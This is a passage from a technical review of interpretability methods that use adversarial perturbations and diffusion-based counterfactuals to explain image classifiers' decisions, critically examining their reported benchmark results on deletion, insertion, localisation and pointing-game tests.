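An ordinary attack exploits directions in which the network's layers enlarge a small change. A linear approximation shows how the penalty counteracts this. Let g be the gradient of the margin and J_l the matrix of derivatives of layer l's activations with respect to the pixels. The perturbation r that minimises the loss then points in the direction

$$r \propto -\Big(\lambda I + \lambda' \sum_l J_l^{\top} J_l\Big)^{-1} g$$

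Without the internal penalty, the attack follows the direction of the gradient. Suppose the penalty covers one layer, and two unrelated patterns of pixel changes affect the margin equally per unit of change in that layer. The network enlarges the first pattern fivefold by the time it reaches the layer and leaves the second at its original size. An ordinary attack will contain five times as much of the first pattern as of the second. With a weight of 10,000 on the layer penalty and 1 on the pixel penalty, the attack contains a fifth as much of the first as of the second, so both patterns disturb the layer equally and the attack no longer benefits from amplification.

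The calculation doesn't refer to objects, so it doesn't by itself explain why the perturbation should fall on the bird and not the branch. Elliott and colleagues argue that the amplified directions lead away from natural images, and that blocking them forces the search into larger and more meaningful changes. Their support is empirical. In an example image, the perturbation became more compact and settled on the object as they extended the penalty to higher layers. The maps also tended to cover the textured interior of an object, such as the knit of a pair of socks, where SmoothGrad marked the edges. Elliott and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. However, they chose these comparison images from cases where the unpenalised attack had missed the object, so the images probably exaggerate the usual benefit.

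### Drawing a box around the object

The weak localisation test used VGG-19 and the first 2,000 ImageNet validation images. Elliott and colleagues tried three kinds of threshold for drawing the box and reported the error rate with the best one for each method.

The perturbation map had an error rate of 0.43. A "guided" version, which multiplies the perturbation by the gradient of the class score, lowered this to 0.41. IG had an error rate of 0.44, SmoothGrad 0.47, and Grad-CAM and RISE 0.48. Without the internal penalty, the blurred map of the attack had an error rate of 0.46, which is still lower than Grad-CAM's.

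The lead over IG is small. A difference of 0.01 amounts to 20 images, and the standard error of a rate measured on 2,000 images is about 0.011. Elliott and colleagues also chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 of the same 2,000 images, while the comparison methods ran with the parameters supplied in their code. The published results cover 105 ranges of layers, and only 9 of them gave the unguided map an error of 0.44 or less on the tuning images. The chosen range scored 0.425 on those images and 0.44 on the full set with the same kind of threshold, which implies about 0.455 on the 1,000 images not used for tuning. The unguided map's advantage over IG could easily be due to tuning.

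The guided map's result is better supported, since 87 of the 105 ranges scored 0.44 or less. But the map multiplies a perturbation by gradient saliency, so its score isn't evidence that perturbations locate objects better than gradients do. The same multiplication also improved Grad-CAM, from 0.48 to 0.45.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests covered 5,000 ImageNet images, again with VGG-19. Deleted pixels became mid-grey. As a control, Elliott and colleagues included a map of the difference between each photograph and a blurred copy. This map highlights fine detail without using the classifier. The table also includes NormGrad, which combines gradients and activations from individual layers.

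| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| NormGrad | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Photograph minus blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Attack without internal penalty, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Attack without internal penalty, σ = 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Attack with internal penalty, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
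| Attack with internal penalty, σ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Attack with internal penalty, σ = 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Attack with internal penalty, σ = 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The best evidence for the internal penalty comes from comparing attacks with and without it at the same blur. The penalty improved both scores in both cases, and only the loss differed. The choice of layers mattered little. Across all 105 layer ranges, the deletion score without blur stayed between 0.073 and 0.100 on the 500 images used for tuning, so even the worst range would have scored better than Grad-CAM.

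Whether the penalised attack beats the comparison methods depends on the blur. Without blur, it has the lowest deletion score in the table, but its insertion score is well below those of Grad-CAM and RISE. At a σ of 1, it is better than NormGrad overall. It ties with Grad-CAM on deletion at a σ of 2.5 and with RISE at a σ of 5, but does worse on insertion in both cases. *Making Sense of Dependence* found the same trade-off between sharp and spread-out maps. The low deletion score is also less impressive than it seems, because a plain attack without blur or penalty scored 0.10, better than Grad-CAM, but had the worst insertion score in the table. This would be expected if deletion scores partly reflect how well a map finds places where the network is easy to disrupt.

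The control, a map made without the classifier, raises more doubt about the whole comparison. It beat gradient saliency on both scores, and also beat the unpenalised attack at the same blur. One likely reason is that photographers focus on their subject, so the finest detail tends to lie on the labelled object. The penalised attack at a σ of 2.5 beat the control by only 0.03 on each score. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from highlighting textured areas, which these two scores can't distinguish from highlighting what the network used.

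### The pointing game

For the pointing game, Elliott and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC and a version of VGG-16 that can assign several classes to one picture. This leaves no single rival class, so they drove the score of the class in question below zero, instead of its margin over a rival. A harder subset contains small objects that share the picture with a distracting class. They also repeated the test with images enlarged by half. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask that changes the network's output most, performed best at the original size.

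| Method | Original size | Hard subset | Enlarged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% | 69.6% |
| Gradient saliency | 76.3% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 89.1% |
| RISE | 86.7% | 75.4% | not tested |
| Extremal Perturbation | 88.0% | 77.3% | 86.4% |
| Attack without internal penalty | 81.2% | 62.9% | 86.0% |
| Attack with internal penalty | 85.1% | 69.0% | 88.2% |

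The penalty again helped, adding 3.9 points at the original image size and 6.1 on the hard subset. The penalised attack clearly beat gradient saliency but came fifth overall, behind the three leading methods in the table and a NormGrad variant. Enlarging the images raised gradient saliency's score by 8.3 points, almost the 8.8 points by which it had trailed the penalised attack. A large part of that gap therefore depends on image size, a test setting unrelated to adversarial search.

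This experiment used a blur with a σ of 48 pixels. Elliott and colleagues note that a blur this wide pulls the map's peak towards the middle of the picture, because it treats everything beyond the border as zero. That could inflate the score, since pointing at the exact centre is right 69.6 percent of the time. They repeated the test with σ limited to 25. The unpenalised attack lost 2.4 points overall and 4.0 on the hard subset, but the penalised attack lost only 0.3 overall and gained 1.5 on the hard subset, so central bias doesn't seem to explain the penalised attack's result.

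### Random weights and known failures

Fine detail in the photograph could produce good scores whatever the network had learned, so the weight-randomisation check matters here. Elliott and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-19 progressively, starting from the output. The highlighted area spread from the object to other objects and textured regions, and had mostly vanished by the time the randomisation reached the second convolution. They judged the change by eye on three images and gave no measure of similarity, so the check shows that the map depends on the weights but gives little indication of how much. The spread to textured regions suggests that texture affects the map when the later layers contain no learned information.

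In the published failures, the map highlights the wrong object. It marks the children near a tricycle, the pipes in an image of a rain barrel, the people in front of an alp, and the legs of the person behind a lawnmower. Elliott and colleagues treat these as localisation errors and suggest that the neighbouring objects support the class. If the network uses children as evidence for a tricycle, the map is faithful. Replacing the children with background and recording the tricycle score would help test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

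### How far the claim of state-of-the-art results holds

Elliott and colleagues conclude that their method achieved state-of-the-art results on several standard benchmarks. By their own figures, this is true of localisation with the guided map and deletion without blur, but not of the pointing game or insertion, where their best map tied for third. The winning maps also differ. The guided map penalises all 14 tested layers and has a wide blur, the deletion map has no blur, and the pointing map penalises a single layer. Anyone explaining a single photograph has to pick one of these maps, and none has all the reported advantages.

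The paper compares the method with IG only on localisation, not on deletion or insertion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) later made those comparisons in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. They tested the perceptual-ball method and many others on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, replacing pixels with a heavily blurred version of the picture. Their scores are in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | VGG-19, insertion | VGG-19, deletion |
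|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual ball | 52.84 | 13.27 | 49.38 | 10.12 |
| IG | 37.38 | 11.56 | 36.58 | 9.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.43 | 18.87 | 44.87 | 14.65 |
| RISE | 55.49 | 17.27 | 49.55 | 11.46 |

The perceptual-ball method beat IG by a wide margin on insertion and lost slightly on deletion. Zhang and McMillan later found the same pattern for IG on convolutional networks. The perceptual-ball method also beat Grad-CAM on three of the four scores. A variant of the pointing game measures how much of a map's total score falls inside the box. The supplement to *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* reports 53.6 percent on this measure for a method labelled APPB, apparently the perceptual-ball method, compared with 51.8 percent for IG and 57.5 percent for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. The search is also slow, taking 7.21 seconds per image compared with 0.09 for Grad-CAM++.

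Wang and colleagues object that a constraint on visual similarity lets the attack disturb classes unrelated to the decision. They measure this by dividing the fall in the original class's score by a quantity that grows as the probabilities of the other classes shift. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet images, the perceptual-ball attack scored 0.735, less than random noise at 1.138. Their own method, Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE), scored 5.959. The metric favours CCE, whose loss directly penalises changes in the other classes' scores. It also puts the perceptual-ball attack at a disadvantage, because that attack stops soon after the decision changes, which keeps the fall in the class score small. The result is still a reason to be careful about reading the map as evidence about one class alone.

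Elliott and colleagues' benchmarks support the claim that the internal penalty makes a perturbation fall on objects more often. The study included no human participants and didn't investigate whether seeing the map helps anyone understand a network better.

### Filtering an ordinary attack

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, leave the attack unconstrained and look for structure in its output. They reason that an attack has to concentrate on the features that matter most to the prediction. Their method, AXAI, has four steps:

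1. Run an l2 version of PGD until it has altered the image, and record the change to every pixel value.
2. Keep only the most extreme changes, the lowest 15 percent and the highest 15 percent.
3. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour and position.
4. Calculate the share of each segment that the kept pixels cover, and show the segments with the highest shares.

The 15 percent comes from an experiment in which Rahnama and Tseng attacked each image again, starting with the most strongly changed pixels and adding more until the decision changed. On average, this took the outer 15 percent at each end of the distribution of pixel changes. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet fell to 0.07 when the attack could alter only the pixels in these two tails, but was 0.88 when it could alter only the middle 70 percent. For an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.16 and 0.78.

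This is weaker support than it seems. Each step of an l2 attack changes pixels in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so the pixels it changes most are those with the largest gradients, and a second attack on them will naturally succeed more often. The experiment confirms that the method finds good places to attack, but not that the network relied on those places in the intact photograph. One set of figures is also erratic. When Rahnama and Tseng widened the attacked middle portion from 70 to 80, 90 and 98 percent, AlexNet's accuracy was 0.78, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.07 respectively. The rise from 0.26 to 0.50 is unexpected, because giving an attack more pixels shouldn't make it less effective.

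They also present statistics to show that the attack behaves consistently. The histogram of pixel changes was nearly symmetric for all but 0.9 to 3.3 percent of test images, depending on the dataset, and the averages did not differ significantly. These results support using the same cut-off for every image. But a histogram doesn't show where the changes are, so two attacks with identical histograms can change entirely different parts of an image.

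A result in the appendix suggests that AXAI may not need an attack at all. On an example image, a single-step l2 attack gave the same explanation as PGD with many steps. Rahnama and Tseng saw small differences between shorter and longer PGD runs only when they used 50 times as many segments. A single l2 step is the gradient of the loss, rescaled, so where one step and many steps select the same segments, AXAI amounts to gradient saliency pooled over segments, and the pooling makes it readable.

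In the most direct test of AXAI's faithfulness, Rahnama and Tseng blurred the top five segments of every image in the ImageNet test set and reclassified the images. Accuracy fell to 43 percent, while blurring the sixth to tenth segments instead lowered accuracy by 22 percent. The order of the segments therefore carries some information. Rahnama and Tseng didn't blur five random segments or the top five from another method, so we can't tell whether AXAI's choice was better than simply picking segments near the middle of the image.

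Rahnama and Tseng compared AXAI with LIME and with SHAP's Gradient Explainer, which builds on IG, using example images and running times. On a CPU, AXAI took 6.6 seconds per explanation, SHAP took 35 and LIME took 105. On a GPU, the times were 1.7, 3.8 and 5.8 seconds. A gradient map would be faster than AXAI because it needs only one backward pass. Rahnama and Tseng describe AXAI's explanations as similar or better, but they report no faithfulness score for LIME or SHAP.

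One of Rahnama and Tseng's examples shows something that a map for a single class could miss. An attack on a photograph of a convertible changed the label to "sports car", and its changes were concentrated on the doors. The two kinds of car have similar wheels, so altering the wheels would do little to separate them. When Rahnama and Tseng blurred the doors in the original photograph, the network again returned "sports car". The blur was a separate intervention, fixed in advance, and its result agreed with the attack. This is the right kind of check, but they report it for only one image.

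### Replacing features to explain a mistake

CCE, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes a map similar to Grad-CAM's before and after a PGD attack, and shows the difference between the two maps rather than the pixel changes. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) object in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that the attack changes the prediction through alterations nobody can see, so it doesn't convincingly explain why the network chose one bird species over another. Their alternative, FG-VCE, explains misclassified images by taking features from correctly classified ones.

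FG-VCE starts with a misclassified image and 20 images of the correct class that the network gets right. It works on the output of the last convolutional layer, a coarse grid in which each cell describes one area of the picture. In a step Zhang and colleagues call saliency partition, it measures each cell's contribution by suppressing the activations around it and recording the change in the prediction. It then replaces the cell that contributes most with an influential cell from one of the 20 other images, choosing the one that best combines similarity to the original with a rise in the correct class's probability. It repeats this until the network gives the correct class, up to 100 times. One map shows where the replacements weakened features, and another shows where they strengthened them. For a cactus wren that the network had classified as a roadrunner, the maps marked the head as evidence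 for the mistake and the foot as evidence for the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues present the cell contributions as approximate Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features, whereas saliency partition measures each cell in only one combination, with all the others present. This makes saliency partition closer to Occlusion applied inside the network. Replacing cells avoids invisible pixel changes but has a similar weakness, because a grid assembled from cells of different photographs may not correspond to any possible image, which leaves no altered picture for a person to inspect.

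They tested the maps on 500 images from two collections, one of bird species and one of dog breeds. These are the results for ResNet-50, in percent, including those for SCOUT, another counterfactual method.

| Method | Birds, insertion | Birds, deletion | Dogs, insertion | Dogs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 35.38 | 13.56 | 33.67 | 12.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.43 | 18.61 | 35.13 | 16.32 |
| RISE | 35.49 | 17.27 | 32.61 | 15.11 |
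| SCOUT | 33.78 | 13.01 | 32.19 | 11.24 |
| CCE (uses PGD) | 40.47 | 11.14 | 39.57 | 12.54 |
| FG-VCE | 43.02 | 10.27 | 42.15 | 12.08 |

FG-VCE beat the PGD-based method on all four scores. On deletion for dogs, however, the difference was less than half a point, and SCOUT did better than both. FG-VCE took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 13.5 for CCE. Saliency partition accounts for only part of the advantage, since FG-VCE still had an insertion score of 41.71 on the birds without it. Apart from the scores, the direct comparison with PGD consists of example maps. FG-VCE's highlights stay closer to the animal in these maps, but that is a judgement about appearance and is little evidence of faithfulness.

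For ten of the other methods, the insertion scores on birds with ResNet-50 have the same digits after the decimal point as the scores Wang and colleagues had published for ImageNet images. Eight of the ten are exactly 20.00 lower. RISE, for example, has 35.49 here and 55.49 there, and Grad-CAM has 36.43 and 56.43. Six of the deletion scores are identical in both sets. Independent measurements on different photographs, with a different number of pixels removed at each step, would not agree in this way, and the paper doesn't explain the match. FG-VCE's deletion score on the birds is also inconsistent, at 10.27 in one table and 9.27 in another. Until someone reruns the comparison, these numbers can't support a ranking of FG-VCE against IG, Grad-CAM or RISE.

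Zhang and colleagues also introduced a metric, the Compact Activation Score. It is the ratio of the fine-grained map's activation to the full map's, divided by the fraction of cells the fine-grained map covers. FG-VCE scored 9.53 on the birds, CCE 7.85 and Grad-CAM 4.58. Halving the number of cells covered while keeping the same share of the activation doubles the score, so the metric favors the small regions that FG-VCE is designed to produce. According to the supplement to *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, they also chose the width of the suppressed area by its combined effect on insertion, deletion and this score. They describe the resulting explanations as more readable for people but did not test this with human readers.

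## Altered images as explanations

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) made adversarial perturbations large enough to see and offered the altered image itself as the explanation. Unlike a heat map of an invisible perturbation, this image shows the colour and direction of the changes.

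### An attack with a fixed size

An ordinary attack looks for the point where the decision changes. Woods and colleagues found that this point often lies too close to the original image for any recognisable feature to appear. They therefore fix the size of the perturbation and let the attack do as much as it can to one class within that limit. Their measure of size is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. An RMSE of 0 means no change, and 1 is the change from an all-black to an all-white image. The attack works as follows:

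1. Choose a class and a size ρ, and start from the original image.
2. While the perturbation is no larger than ρ, change the pixels along the gradient of that class's probability.
3. When the perturbation exceeds ρ, shrink it.
4. Keep alternating, with every pixel held within its valid range.

The positive version raises the probability of the chosen class and the negative version lowers it. Neither has to change the network's decision. A positive explanation of the predicted class only increases the network's confidence in that class, so not every image produced this way is a counterfactual image.

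One of their examples is a photograph of a sandwich, altered with a ρ of 0.075, or about 19 shades out of 255 for a typical pixel value. The positive image for "doughnut" has the beginnings of a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and the negative image loses the sandwich's round shape. The positive image for "sandwich" shows a filling that could be peppers or tomatoes, with a hint of lettuce, and the negative image has a smoother bun and a rounder outline. The two "doughnut" images together suggest that the network associates the class with a round outline and a central hole. The photograph has only the outline, so a heat map of it could not show the hole.

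When the target class was horse, the attack added legs and turned a textured patch in the upper left into a saddle. A positive image therefore shows what the network associates with a class, even one that played no part in the decision, by altering whatever is already in the photograph. The negative image for the predicted class comes closer to explaining the decision, because it removes things that were in the photograph.

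Reading these images takes judgement. In a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the attack that produced the positive image for "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues took the body as evidence for "cat", because the attack had kept its structure, and the face as evidence against. But the attack altered both regions, so these opposite conclusions depend on the reader's impression of what it preserved. People can disagree even on the simpler question of whether an altered image still shows the original class. For a separate training experiment, two annotators judged this for strongly altered CIFAR-10 images and agreed on 72 of the 106 images that both had seen.

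### Why the network has to be robust

Enlarging a perturbation on an ordinary network only produces more visible static. Woods and colleagues showed this by applying the same attack, with an RMSE of 0.15, to four CIFAR-10 networks. The images for the ordinary network looked like static. Some features began to appear for a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), but its images for "car" and "cat" were nearly alike. Clear features appeared only for the two networks trained with a new penalty, one of which also had adversarial training.

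The penalty added to the training loss is the sum of the squared derivatives of one class's score with respect to all the pixels, with the class chosen at random for each training image. It makes the network's output change slowly as the pixels change, so small scattered changes have little effect and an attack has to make larger changes to move the score.

### The overlap argument against Grad-CAM and LIME

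Woods and colleagues also used attacks to argue against existing attribution maps. They reasoned that if a map reliably explained a decision, an adversarial perturbation should mainly change the places the map marks. They tested this on a network that detects lung nodules, using 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which contain a nodule. The network could propose up to five points per X-ray, and a nodule counted as found if its centre lay within 2.5 cm of one of them. The network's sensitivity was 66 percent.

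On an example X-ray, LIME marked segments that made no intuitive sense, while Grad-CAM highlighted the high-contrast border of the nodule, which the network could plausibly use. The adversarial perturbation did not systematically overlap with either map, and Woods and colleagues concluded that neither map reliably shows the main factors behind the network's output. They attribute this to both methods' use of a linear approximation to describe a highly non-linear network, which an imperceptible change to the image can invalidate.

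The premise doesn't hold, because the parts of an image that support a label can differ from the parts where the label is easiest to change. For the three-pixel classifier in the first section, IG and the smallest l2 perturbation rank different pixels first. Approximation error can't be the reason, because that classifier is linear. On the X-ray, the border of the nodule could be the evidence for "nodule" even if the easiest way to lower the score is to add a faint pattern somewhere else.

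The argument is weaker still because the perturbation came from an ordinary network. Woods and colleagues write that such perturbations do little to explain how a network works, so they can't be used to show that Grad-CAM fails. Mądry and colleagues had also found that repeated attacks on one image give almost unrelated perturbations, so another run might have overlapped differently. Woods and colleagues judged the overlap by eye and illustrated it with one X-ray. A fairer test is to plant a perturbation in a known place, as in the experiments described in a later section.

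Their comparison on robust networks is more informative, though it is also visual. For the cat photograph, Grad-CAM produced nearly the same map for "cat" and for "truck", while the two altered images had little in common. For a picture of a truck that the network had mistaken for a car, the positive image for "truck" added a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the confidence in "truck" rose sharply. Grad-CAM can't show that such a gap is missing, but its nearly identical maps for two classes aren't necessarily wrong, since the network may use the same region to judge both.

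The paper reports no deletion, insertion or other faithfulness score for the altered images. To compare networks, Woods and colleagues looked at one photograph altered towards each of ten classes and picked the most compelling image for each class. The network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training produced seven of the ten images they picked. They call for a study with human operators, and later sections cover such experiments.

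### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Changing an image's pixels to raise a class's score produces a grainy copy of the original on an ordinary network, but a picture resembling the class on an adversarially trained one. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, which averages its answers over many noisy copies of the image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people made the networks more robust.

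There are competing explanations. One holds that accurate classifiers exploit small differences that people overlook, and that robust training makes these differences useless. Another holds that a classifier implicitly learns what images in general look like, and that its gradients reflect this. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a geometric account. Natural photographs fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, and a step off it adds something like static. If training penalises the size of the gradient, the loss splits into parts:

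$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

The first term rewards correct classification, which requires the score f to change along the surface, so it conflicts with the second term. Neither term conflicts with the third, because all the training images lie on the surface. Training can therefore shrink the off-surface part of the gradient with little effect on classification, and the remaining gradient points towards other plausible images. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the network's response due to off-surface noise equals the off-surface share of the squared gradient.

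They add that an ideal classifier's gradient would ignore even realistic changes that are irrelevant to the class, such as a different background. To illustrate this, they placed the letter "A" next to handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

In their main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust. At first, the networks became less sensitive to off-surface noise while their sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply. At an intermediate level of robustness, the gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The researchers present this as strong empirical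 support but say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect.

The results of Woods and colleagues don't fully fit this pattern. On ImageNet, they described the altered images as becoming simpler and more coherent as they increased the penalty, even for networks with an accuracy below 24 percent. The difference may come from what each group measured. Srinivas and colleagues compared single gradients with those of a model of real images, whereas Woods and colleagues looked at images altered over many steps. A network could have a simple, recognisable stereotype of a class and still classify real photographs badly, in which case a clear altered image would be weak evidence of the network's accuracy.

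### What robust training costs, and whether saliency gains too

The explained network is different from the ordinary one and usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the network behind the cat and truck images was 68.4 percent accurate, compared with 92.2 percent for the ordinary version. The most attack-resistant ImageNet network of Woods and colleagues reached 42.2 percent instead of 65.6. On cropped objects from the COCO photograph collection, accuracy fell from 77.3 to 45.2 percent, while always answering "person" would have scored 31.4. The loss can be smaller with adversarial training alone. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (Boychev, 2023) reports 85 percent for a robust CIFAR-10 network and about 93 percent for a standard one.

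*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) suggests that the loss of accuracy can be even smaller. Training against very small perturbations gave interpretable features and accuracy comparable to that of standard training, but little robustness. With the penalty used by Woods and colleagues, many perturbations still looked like random noise at a setting with 84.5 percent accuracy. The changes looked deliberate only at a much stronger setting, where accuracy was 56.5 percent.

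A robust network's altered images may not explain the ordinary network, even if the two are equally accurate. If the ordinary network relies on faint patterns that people overlook, then the altered image that looks like static is a faithful explanation of it, and the readable image describes a network that has learned to do without those patterns. Deploying the robust network solves this problem, but only where its accuracy is acceptable. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, consider the usual drop in accuracy unacceptable in the clinic.

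Robust training also improves gradient saliency. Research on readable gradients studies the gradient itself, which a saliency map plots and an attack follows at each step. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the gradients of robust networks highlighted the informative regions and ignored distractors. Boreiko and colleagues note that gradient-based maps of ordinary networks often miss diseased parts of the retina, and they describe robust networks' gradients as more interpretable. In Boychev's examples, IG maps were smoother on the robust network. SmoothGrad achieves some of the same effect without retraining by computing the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier.

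Woods and colleagues compared their images with Grad-CAM on robust networks, but not with gradient saliency or IG on the same networks, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the attack and how much from the training. The attack probably has some advantage over saliency even on a robust network, because it recomputes the gradient over many steps and produces colours and shapes, while a saliency map usually keeps only the size of each derivative. How much this improves faithfulness is unknown.

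### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, leave the classifier's weights alone and put a filter in front of it. Their method, ACE, adds a little noise to an image and lets a diffusion model remove it, which also removes the faint patterns that ordinary attacks exploit. The attack then looks for an image x′ that minimises

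$$L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

where F_τ is the filter with noise level τ, L is the classifier's loss for the target class y′, and d is the distance from the original image. ACE proceeds in four steps:

1. Filter the current image, using 5 of the diffusion model's 50 noise levels for the CelebA face photographs.
2. Classify the filtered image and compute the gradient of the loss back through the filter.
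3. Update the unfiltered image with PGD, and repeat for 50 steps.
4. Mark the areas that changed most, and use the diffusion model to redraw the picture so that everything outside them matches the original.

The last step is there because the filter also changes things like hair that have nothing to do with the target class.

ACE explains an ordinary classifier without retraining it, but the diffusion model determines which changes can appear. If the classifier relies on faint high-frequency patterns, the diffusion model filters them out and the explanation doesn't show them. The diffusion model can also add changes. When Jeanneret and colleagues passed altered faces through it again, the combinations of changed attributes became more like those in the training data. They think this happened because the model had learned which attributes go together. A change that accompanies a new smile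 may therefore reflect what the diffusion model learned about faces rather than what the classifier uses.

Jeanneret and colleagues checked two of their findings with real photographs. Many altered images that turned "young" into "old" had a frown, so the researchers photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed. Other images suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. Because no filter was applied to the photographs, these tests are better evidence of faithfulness than any similarity score, although they cover only a handful of pictures.

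ACE's results were weaker on ImageNet, where it reached the target class for 47 to 97 percent of images, depending on the pair of classes and the distance measure. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) handles ImageNet classifiers by constraining the classifier's gradient with that of a separate robust network, so the resulting image depends on both networks.

Later methods increasingly use attribution maps to decide which region of an image may change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) selects the region with existing visual explanation methods, then combines an adversarial attack with a diffusion model. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) guides the diffusion model directly with the classifier's gradients and allows changes only around the 5 or 10 percent of pixels with the largest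 gradients. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) chooses the region with SmoothGrad and stops once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

Such methods can't provide independent support for the maps they use. Guo and colleagues point out that MaskDiME's edits agree with a SmoothGrad map of the classifier, but close agreement is expected because the method forbids edits where the gradient is small. They also acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on ImageNet. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead builds the classifier into the diffusion model so that people can switch named concepts on and off. The method therefore explains its built-in classifier rather than one that someone already has.

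### How researchers score altered images

The flip rate is the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. FID measures how far the altered images as a group are from real photographs, using another network's features. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that it flatters methods that leave most pixels untouched, and they introduced sFID, which compares the altered images with photographs other than their own originals. In their tests on age, an unfinished version of ACE's images had a better FID than a filtered version, 3.93 to 4.23, but a worse sFID, 6.71 to 6.20. For faces, another network counts how many attributes changed, and COUT measures how far the classifier's output shifts from the old class to the new one. Zeng and colleagues give these results for changing whether a CelebA face smiles:

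| Method | Flip rate (higher is better) | FID (lower) | sFID (lower) | Attributes changed (lower) | COUT (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, l1 distance | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

FiRe has the worst COUT here but is best or tied for best on every other metric. Early stopping partly explains this. On a sharper set of face photographs, switching it off raised COUT from 0.62 to 0.66 but worsened FID from 1.98 to 3.47. COUT thus improves when the image is changed more than the decision requires, which is a dubious merit in an explanation meant to show the smallest sufficient change.

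None of these scores establishes that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. An ordinary imperceptible adversarial perturbation would flip nearly every decision, look realistic and change no facial attributes, but a person could not see what it had changed. Guo and colleagues note that counterfactual images have no ground truth to check them against.

The scores also can't be compared with deletion and insertion scores. Deletion and insertion tests need a ranking of pixels and a fixed replacement such as black or blur, whereas a counterfactual image supplies its own replacement values and no ranking. Grad-CAM produces no image whose realism FID could measure. Subtracting the original from the altered image would give a map to rank, but a deletion test using that ranking wouldn't evaluate the counterfactual change. For the sandwich, the map might mark the middle of the bun. Blackening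 it would measure how much the network relied on that part of the bun, not whether a hole there would make the sandwich look more like a doughnut.

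## Ranking pixels by how easily an attack succeeds on them

An attack can also explain a decision without anyone looking at the perturbation. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) restrict an attack to some of the pixels and measure the smallest perturbation that still changes the decision. If a tiny change to a few pixels is enough, those pixels matter. They use this measure to score other people's attribution maps, and their own method, Greedy-AS, is designed to optimise it.

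### Two criteria without a replacement value

For an image x with predicted class y, and a set S of pixels that the attack may alter, the quantity is

$$\varepsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every pixel } i \text{ outside } S$$

The highest-ranked pixels in an attribution map form the relevant set S_r, and the other pixels form its complement. Robustness-S_r is the size of the smallest successful perturbation confined to the relevant pixels, and it should be small if the map is good. The complementary criterion is the size of the smallest successful perturbation confined to the remaining pixels. It should be large, because a good map leaves no important pixels in the complement. Hsieh and colleagues compute both for relevant sets containing from 5 to 45 percent of the pixels in steps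 of 5, plot the values against the size of the set, and report the area under each curve.

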